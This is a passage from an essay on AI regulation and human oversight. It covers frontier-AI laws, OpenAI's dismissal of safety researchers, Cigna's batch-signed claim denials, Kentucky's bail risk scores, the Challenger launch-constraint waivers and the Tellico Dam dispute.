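| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model; report serious incidents | Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model; report serious incidents | None, but the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework |
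| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | None in the final version |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties to assess and reduce severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its commitment not to proceed when risk is unacceptable is worded as a prohibition, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code works much like the voluntary frameworks. The main addition is the Commission's power to pull a model from the market, which a company can't change.

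Even the reporting duties have gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that they depend on how one defines a "serious incident". OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and LawAI suspects this was partly because the definition is legally uncertain.

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to the website TensorFeed, the law's strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, which makes a voluntary commitment enforceable while it remains in the framework. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

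The companies have also separated their legally required promises from their voluntary ones. OpenAI publishes a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirements and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. California would presumably enforce the promises in a company's compliance document, so the more ambitious ones may remain voluntary.

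New York's legislature came closest to a ban in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this clause and brought the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, close to California's. A developer in either state can therefore disclose a serious risk and still release the model legally.

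### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Because there are few outside prohibitions, much depends on employees who are willing to object. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the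 job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company may legitimately keep secrets, even from evaluators, and a careless disclosure about a model with Critical cyber abilities could do serious damage. But an evaluator learns little if the staff who deal with it fear losing their jobs over what they say to it.

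Other evidence suggests that objections could still succeed at OpenAI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra's release to safety concerns voiced by OpenAI's own researchers. The halt came 11 days before the firings were announced. The two events are compatible if the company listens to objections made through internal channels and punishes some kinds of contact outside them. An employee deciding whether to speak up would then need to know exactly which kinds of outside contact are punished, and the public accounts don't make that clear.

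SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover private evaluators such as METR. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report that the company has broken its own rules, and it bars non-disparagement terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises are useful, but Anthropic's board can amend the policy that contains them.

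## Insurance denials at Cigna and bail scores in Kentucky

An employee can object to a decision only after looking at it. At the American health insurer Cigna, doctors signed denials that software had selected, reportedly without opening the patients' files, so they seem to have added almost nothing to the software's decision. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, but within a few years the judges had largely gone back to their earlier habits and the score had lost much of its influence.

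### Signing denials in batches

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses it will cover each one for. If a claim pairs a listed test or treatment with any other diagnosis, the software marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary. A medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, then signs the denial. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they signed denials in batches, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

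According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases.

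These doctors were a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since Cigna needed their signature to deny a claim. Cigna hasn't published how often they refused to sign, so we can't tell whether they changed any decisions. If the 1.2-second figure is right, they can't have refused often, because in that time a doctor might notice that a whole batch looked odd, but not that one patient had an unusual history.

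Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient lost care. Its lawyers dispute the 1.2-second figure in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), and say that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

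The lawyers also argue that PXDX only picked out claims that Cigna had a right to deny. A doctor would have nothing to add if coverage depended only on the pairing of two codes, but medical necessity can depend on the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor then read the file and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

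One case doesn't give an error rate, but it does show a kind of mistake that someone reading the file could correct and a comparison of codes could not. Few patients get that kind of review. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. If that held for the 300,000 claims, about 285,000 denials would have stood even if every appeal had succeeded.

### The cost of a real review

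Before PXDX, a nurse screened doubtful claims and a medical director reviewed them. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, Cigna found it less expensive to pay the bill. The slow review therefore protected patients by making small denials unprofitable, though probably nobody intended this.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list, and then added it. It expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denied claim. If a proper review had cost even $200, the reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, and Cigna would have lost money by denying the claims.

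Time was as much an obstacle to manual review as money. Spending ten minutes on each of 300,000 denials would take 50,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 156 doctors. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team created PXDX, said manual reviews would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors.

Muney has a point about waste. Cigna had been paying every claim for the nerve test without looking at any files, which was no more careful than denying them without looking. People with insurance also end up paying for unneeded tests. An insurer could reasonably decide that a $200 test isn't worth a doctor's time, but then it should say that the denial came from an automatic coverage rule, and not send a letter with a doctor's signature under the words "not medically necessary".

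### The lawsuits and the state laws

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case. According to Cigna, he found that the patients could not identify anything in their plans that required coverage of their claims or ruled out a system like PXDX. He let two other claims go ahead, one that Cigna breached its duty to run the plans in the members' interest and one that it broke California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) says he did so because of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Cigna might have had an easier defence without that requirement.

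The case has moved slowly. Of the six patients suing at the time of the ruling, two remained by August 2026, after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another from the surviving claims. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the schedule in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides will argue until March 2027 about whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone whose claims PXDX denied. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut. If either side makes Cigna's documents public, they could settle how long doctors spent on each claim and how often they disagreed with the software.

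Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna introduced PXDX, but a signature was enough to make that requirement look satisfied. The patients cite a California statute under which only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny care on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's rules.

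Newer laws describe the review in more detail. A California law in force since January 2025 bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a clinician to make the decision and consider the patient's own circumstances. An Arizona law in force since mid-2026 goes further, requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This would rule out signing 50 denials at a time. But it will be hard to enforce unless regulators ask for the sort of records that ProPublica obtained, because a denial letter looks the same whether the doctor spent a second or an hour on it.

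### Kentucky's bail scores

Kentucky had trouble getting people to use an algorithm at all. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. The judge can require money bail, a sum the defendant must put up to leave jail. Kentucky's risk tool uses information such as the defendant's criminal record to rate the risk that they will miss court or be arrested again as low, moderate or high.

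The 2011 law gave judges this score along with a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason not to. The recommendation had its own effect, because bail decisions changed when it changed, even though the predictions stayed the same. Kentucky had moved from logging a risk towards a threshold with an action attached, although judges could waive that action themselves.

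In 2018, Megan Stevenson, a law professor then at George Mason University, published a study that used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions before and after the law. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the score became mandatory, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

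The law at first changed the bail terms for about 130 of every 1,000 defendants, and after four and a half years for fewer than 65. These are net figures, so they miss any cases in which the score made one judge stricter and another more lenient. A before-and-after comparison also can't fully separate the score's effect from that of other changes at the time, and the 2011 law was a broad reform that also changed drug sentencing. But the timing of the first jump fits the new rule closely, and it's hard to think of another part of the reform that would have changed bail terms so suddenly.

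The score considerably reduced the number of defendants who had to pay for release, at least for a while, but had much less effect on how many were released. Stevenson found only a small rise in the share released, presumably because many of those spared money bail would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also rose somewhat. As with the banned account in the Tumbler Ridge case, whether a check is binding depends on which action is meant.

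Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told The Intercept that judges were overriding the tool's findings. One motive for drifting back may be concern for their legitimacy. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges' own reasoning, examines how this concern affects their use of scores, since a score can misrepresent a defendant's risk in ways that undermine trust in the score and in the official who relies on it. Blame probably matters too, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may read about it in the newspaper, but nobody can identify the detained defendant who would have stayed out of trouble.

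The drift doesn't prove that judges were wrong. They have information the tool doesn't use, such as a credible threat against a witness, and they may have noticed that missed court dates had increased. To tell good overrides from bad ones, researchers would have to compare outcomes for the two groups of defendants, which is difficult because a person in jail can't miss a hearing.

### Do people correct an algorithm's mistakes?

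A reviewer can lower the number of errors or raise it. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer catches a share c of those errors, but also overturns a share f of the correct outputs. The final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f,

so the review helps only when ec is greater than (1 − e)f. Take an algorithm that is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer who catches 30% of its errors. If the reviewer overturns 5% of the correct outputs, the error rate rises from 10% to 11.5%. The better the algorithm, the more correct outputs there are to spoil, and the more selective the reviewer has to be. A doctor who signs everything has c and f both at zero and leaves the error rate where it was.

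People therefore need to be able to tell the algorithm's errors from its correct outputs. Green and Chen tested whether they can in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), with participants recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants read short profiles of criminal defendants or loan applicants and predicted how likely each was to break the terms of release or fail to repay. Some worked alone and others saw an algorithm's risk estimate. The researchers varied how they presented the estimate, for example by asking for the participant's own prediction first or by adding an explanation.

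Seeing the algorithm's estimate generally made people more accurate than they were on their own. But however the estimate was presented, participants were poor judges of their own accuracy and the algorithm's. They also didn't adjust how much they relied on the algorithm to how well it was doing, which is the skill that c and f depend on.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants also showed racial bias when they departed from the algorithm. They were 36.4% more likely to raise a risk estimate for a black defendant than for a white one, and 21.5% less likely to lower it. Human review added unfairness in this experiment, though it is often meant to reduce an algorithm's unfairness.

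The participants in these experiments weren't judges and had only a few lines of text, no training and little at stake, so the experiments may understate what a professional could do with a full file and a defendant in the room. But Kentucky's judges had all of those advantages and still used the same tool quite differently from one year to the next, which is some reason to doubt that the experimental setting fully explains the results.

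The two cases also involve different psychology. People often blame rubber-stamping on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, but that may not explain the Cigna denials. A doctor with 1.2 seconds and no file has no other evidence to neglect, so training in critical thinking would not help. Kentucky's judges showed the opposite tendency, trusting their own judgement over the tool's.

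More recent research hasn't been much more encouraging. *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues as evidence that overseers can miss wrong outputs or fail to intervene effectively, and that oversight can introduce its own errors. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do well where people were better than the AI and badly where the AI was better, which fits the formula. As algorithms improve, a reviewer of fixed skill becomes more likely to do net harm on ordinary cases, though a reviewer who steps in only for rare and serious failures could still be worth having.

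### The case against requiring a reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) applies this evidence to a survey of 40 such policies and finds two faults. First, people are unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, the promise of a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool that would be indefensible on its own, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes, and when something goes wrong, the agency or the vendor can blame that person.

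Green's survey does not cover Cigna, a private company, but the case fits the second point well. A letter saying that a computer had compared two codes would have invited complaints from patients and regulators. A doctor's signature made the same decision look like a medical judgment. An executive who helped conceive PXDX told ProPublica that the legal department had approved the idea.

Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. This would probably have stopped a government agency from adopting a system like PXDX, because no agency could have produced evidence that a one-second review catches errors. The process would also be slow, and when an agency doesn't adopt an algorithm,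 people keep making the decisions, with faults of their own.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do it. It treats this as a design problem rather than a reason to reject oversight. An organisation should assign the role explicitly, train people for it, and give them enough time, information and control over the system to act. It should also have people monitor the system at different levels. For example, a radiologist might correct one report while a colleague looks for a pattern of errors across thousands.

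At Cigna, the second kind of reviewer could have been more useful than the first. A doctor could find bad entries on the PXDX list without opening 300,000 files, by reading a random sample of 200 denials for each test and removing any test for which too many were wrong. If 10% of denials for a test were mistaken, the sample would contain about 20 of them. At ten minutes a file, reading all 200 would take about 33 hours.

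Both sides agree that a reviewer with no time, information or authority is useless. They disagree about how often institutions will provide these things without having to prove it, and Green's pessimism seems better founded. An organisation usually buys an algorithm to save staff time, so a reviewer who needs ten minutes per case threatens that saving. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green making a similar point about the people who review Gmail account bans, who "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases. Reviewing only a sample of decisions partly solves this, because the work doesn't grow with the number of decisions, but it doesn't help a person whose wrong denial wasn't in the sample.

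### What European law asks of the reviewer

The European Union has two rules on the subject. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still contest the outcome, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

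Baum and Laux point out that Article 22, as worded, depends only on whether a human took part, so someone who approves everything might satisfy it. Under stricter guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a token gesture isn't enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank employee who signs the refusal would not necessarily take the process outside Article 22. By the same reasoning, software like PXDX might count as having made the decision before any doctor saw the claim.

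Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. It requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

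That is close to a list of what Cigna's doctors lacked, though the article sets no minimum time per case and no maximum error rate for reviewers. Baum and Laux acknowledge that it is hard to specify when oversight is effective enough, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". They suggest that a system could show reviewers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. A hospital or court could go further by adding cases with known errors to see how many its reviewers catch.

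Organisations may have longer to prepare for Article 14 than the Act first allowed. The Act passed in 2024 with a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states both backed later dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

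## The launch constraint on the space shuttle Challenger

Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets, had much of what Cigna's doctors lacked. He had the data, engineers to analyse it and the authority to stop a launch. In July 1985 he placed a "launch constraint", NASA's term for a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching, on the shuttle because of damage to the boosters' seals. He then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's on 28 January 1986. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

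President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the accident. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the seals' history back to the 1970s through memos, test results and testimony.

### The seals and their missing backup

Each booster was a steel tube packed with solid fuel. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made it in segments in Utah, and crews at Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked them. At each "field joint" between segments, two thin rubber O-rings had to stop burning gas from escaping through the wall. The first ring was supposed to seal the joint at ignition, and the second was a backup. Putty shielded them from the heat. The joint between the tube and the nozzle also had two O-rings.

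In 1977 Thiokol tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The pressure bent the joint open, although the designers had expected it to close, and the gap could grow too wide for the second ring to seal. Engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre that managed the boosters, said that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the gap would cause significant problems, and the basic design did not change.

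NASA first classed the field joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that the crew could die only if both O-rings failed. After more tests, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. In December 1982 it changed the classification to "Criticality 1", meaning that the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle.

NASA's rules required such systems to survive one failure and still end the mission safely, so the joint needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. Two shuttle managers said NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied this and said people in the programme considered the boosters one of its least worrisome parts. Many managers kept treating the second ring as a working backup. Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as 1R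 five weeks after the accident.

### How damage became acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. These four flights did most to change what they would accept:

| Flight | What inspectors found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a field-joint ring | Not raised at the top-level review before the next flight |
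| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Marshall recorded that it was no constraint on future launches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in two field joints, after the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| 51-B, April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring had never sealed and the second was eroded | Mulloy imposed the launch constraint |

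After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. That left a margin of about 5%, and the calculation assumed that the first ring would seal. On flight 51-B, the first ring failed to seal and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum.

A safety test probably caused much of the joint damage. Before each flight, crews pumped air into the joints to check that the rings sealed. Putty could hide a faulty ring at low pressure, so NASA raised the pressure in stages. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, and hot gas could later reach the rings through them. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights at the original pressure, 56% at double that pressure and 88% at four times. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes but accepted them because the test was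 unreliable at lower pressure. Their remedy after 51-B was to test every nozzle joint at the highest pressure.

### A constraint waived for every flight

Under a 1980 Marshall definition, a launch constraint remained in place until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy described a looser standard to the commission. He considered whether the latest damage was within previous experience and whether the earlier reasons for accepting it still held.

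Six shuttles flew between the constraint and Challenger, and five came back with heat damage or erosion on a nozzle O-ring. Under the written definition, each of those flights made the next waiver harder to justify. But Mulloy judged new damage against past experience, so more damage could make the next waiver easier to justify by widening that experience. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called this way of deciding "a kind of Russian roulette".

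Mulloy had imposed the constraint, and only he could waive it. NASA's rules required his office to report it to the programme's managers at Johnson Space Center, but the office didn't. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the headquarters official above him, did not know of the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's flight. Neither did the launch director, Gene Thomas.

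Telling them might not have been enough. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of O-ring erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Headquarters did not order a repair, although the commission later judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require one before the next launch.

The constraint also concerned the wrong joint. Its written record covered the nozzle joint, but the gas that destroyed Challenger escaped through a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he hadn't constrained the field joint too. He answered that engineers had not seen a second ring erode there, though the field joint was the one whose second ring NASA had stopped counting as a backup. Strictly enforcing the constraint would have grounded the whole fleet, including Challenger, but NASA could then have repaired the nozzle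 joint, lifted the constraint and left the field joint as it was.

Challenger's last flight did not even have a recorded waiver. In December, Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-open problems closed, and Thiokol requested closure, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the commission that he "was asked to do it". On 23 January, staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error and that he had rejected the request. Because the problem was marked closed, the final review included no reminder of the constraint.

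### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. An O-ring in a booster had a fraction of a second to spring back into a widening gap, and cold rubber springs back slowly. Thiokol had measured this effect in 1985 by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

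At 8:45 that evening Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and Kennedy. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the rings had reached 53°F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch, and he recalled saying roughly that the shuttle might then have to wait until April. The launch complied with the existing rule, which set a minimum air temperature of 31°F. It was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

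The managers also had a reasonable technical point, because gas had passed a ring on a flight at 75°F too. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the recovered boosters, replied that the damage was much worse on the coldest flight, but he had no data to quantify the effect.

Hardy also said that he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice, so Challenger would probably have stayed on the ground if Thiokol had repeated its recommendation not to launch. NASA's managers never had to overrule Thiokol, because the company changed its recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, testified that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said that Thiokol had asked for the break.

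Thiokol's staff planned to leave the call for five minutes but stayed off for about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it.

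A readiness review normally requires the contractor to show that its hardware is ready. Lund told the commission that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready" that evening, and that he noticed the reversal only days later. Thiokol could not prove that the seal would fail, and nobody could have proved that it would hold at 26°F, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case. OpenAI's on-call responders also seem to have required proof that stopping was necessary in June 2026, when they advised that it was not required.

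The flight records contained better evidence than anyone presented. The managers compared only flights with damaged rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The commission also included flights with undamaged rings and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged field-joint rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

Those four cold flights also all came after NASA had raised the test pressure in the field joints, which could itself explain some of the damage. Of the 15 flights at the higher pressure, six had field-joint damage, including all four cold ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four being among the six would be 15 in 1,365, or about 1.1%. People drew the line between cold and warm after the accident, so that figure somewhat overstates the evidence that cold mattered, but it would have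 been a good answer to a manager who asked for data.

Moore, Aldrich and Thomas did not hear about the argument before the launch. Mulloy thought it could be settled at his level because the launch broke no rule and Thiokol had withdrawn its objection. Thomas told the commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of Thiokol's recommendation.

### Schedule pressure or normalised deviance

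The simplest explanation is that NASA launched to protect its schedule. It hoped to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, had strained its resources to fly nine in 1985, and had scheduled 15 for 1986. It held Challenger's readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. The commission found no evidence of pressure from outside NASA, but it concluded that Thiokol's managers had dropped their recommendation against launching, at Marshall's urging, in order to accommodate a major customer.

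The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), accepts that pressure to fly was important but rejects the view that managers knowingly gambled with lives. She went to the archives expecting to find misconduct, but came to think that the managers had made a mistake through a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. When engineers found unexpected damage, they first treated it as a raised risk, then analysed it, identified a cause and reclassified it as acceptable. They judged the next damage against this looser standard.

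Each step looked sensible at the time. Nobody had built anything like the shuttle before, so engineers expected some damage. The damage seemed random, and flights without damage often followed a fix.

Several facts support Vaughan. NASA first accepted erosion in the early 1980s, when the shuttle flew only a few times a year. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flying at normal temperatures. And only hours before the teleconference, where they resisted a new weather limit, NASA managers had obeyed an existing one by calling off that day's launch because of crosswinds. Managers who put the schedule above everything would have been unlikely to do that.

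Other facts fit her account less well. By the summer of 1985, some engineers did not regard the damage as normal. Boisjoly warned his managers in July that a failed field joint could cost lives. His colleague Robert Ebeling told the team working on the seals that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it solved the problem.

Vaughan also argues that the managers' supposed violations conformed to NASA's rules. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement to report launch constraints to the programme's managers, which the Rogers Commission cites by paragraph. But the commission also found that NASA's reporting rules were scattered over many documents and that people disagreed about which ones applied, so Marshall may have believed it was complying.

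Normalisation explains the waivers better than customer pressure does, because Mulloy granted them without anyone having to press him. It explains less about the teleconference, where Thiokol's head of engineering opposed the launch and then changed his position within hours. Customer pressure probably mattered more there.

### What NASA changed, and the loss of Columbia

NASA redesigned the field joint, adding a third O-ring, a metal lip to keep the joint from opening, and heaters to keep the rubber warm. Shuttles did not fly again until September 1988. The commission had also recommended strict limits on late cargo changes and a flight rate that matched NASA's resources, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* addresses this. Reagan eased the schedule pressure further by taking most commercial satellites off the shuttle.

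Nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the teleconference. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware, so the safety staff worked for the official whose projects they were checking. In 1986 NASA created a safety office at headquarters whose head reported to the agency's administrator.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance matter. In August 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that engineers who wanted images of the wing in orbit had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

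The board also found that the safety staff were still not independent. The headquarters office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff, who were funded by the programme they were supposed to check. The board recommended giving headquarters that authority and a separate budget. It also recommended that an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, decide on every waiver of a technical requirement. Mulloy had been responsible for having the boosters ready to fly when he granted his waivers.

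## The Tellico Dam: a required study and a prohibition

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned corporation, could not waive the law that stopped its Tellico Dam in 1977, whereas Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint without telling his superiors. The almost finished dam stood unused until Congress exempted it in 1979. An earlier law had also halted the work, but TVA could end that halt itself by producing an adequate report.

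The earlier law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, requires a federal agency to study a major project's significant environmental effects and feasible alternatives before building, funding or approving it. This study is called an environmental impact statement. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbade agencies to do anything that would jeopardise a listed species or destroy habitat critical to it. Lawyers call NEPA's requirement procedural, because it governs how an agency decides, and the Endangered Species Act's prohibition substantive, because it limits what the agency may decide.

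### The 21-month halt

TVA began the project on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. It planned to flood 16,500 acres, including good farmland and the sites of old Cherokee towns. It expected the project to provide flood control, boating, enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes and a new community of about 40,000 people.

TVA filed an impact statement in June 1971 but then argued that NEPA didn't require one, because work had started before the law took effect. A federal judge disagreed and in January 1972 ordered TVA to stop until it had filed an adequate statement. Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Tennessee Valley Auth* (1972) notes that TVA had already spent almost half the project's money.

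The judge lifted the order in October 1973, and TVA resumed work on the same dam. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1974), the court found the new statement's discussion of alternatives less than definitive, but good enough for a dam that was already half built. That reasoning rewards an agency for starting early, since the more it builds before the study, the less thoroughly the study has to cover alternatives.

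The study delayed the dam without changing the decision to build it, but the delay may have given the government time to list the fish whose protection later stopped the project. In the first half of 1977, TVA told Congress it was ready to close the gates and fill the reservoir. Without the 21-month halt, it might have been ready in mid-1975, a few months before the listing. This is a rough estimate, because the work might not have kept the same pace.

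### The snail darter in court

In August 1973, with the order still in force, David Etnier, a fish biologist at the University of Tennessee, found a previously unknown three-inch fish in the river. The fish, later named the snail darter, fed on snails in fast water over clean gravel, and a reservoir would have destroyed that habitat. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act four months after the discovery. Opponents of the dam petitioned the Secretary of the Interior in January 1975, and he listed the fish as endangered that autumn. TVA searched more than 60 other rivers and streams but found no snail darters.

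TVA kept building, and in February 1976 the opponents sued. The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably jeopardise the species but refused to stop construction. The project was about 80% complete, and stopping would have wasted $53 million of the $78 million spent. An appeals court reversed this decision in January 1977, reasoning that courts cannot calculate how much must be spent on a dam before the dam is worth more than a species.

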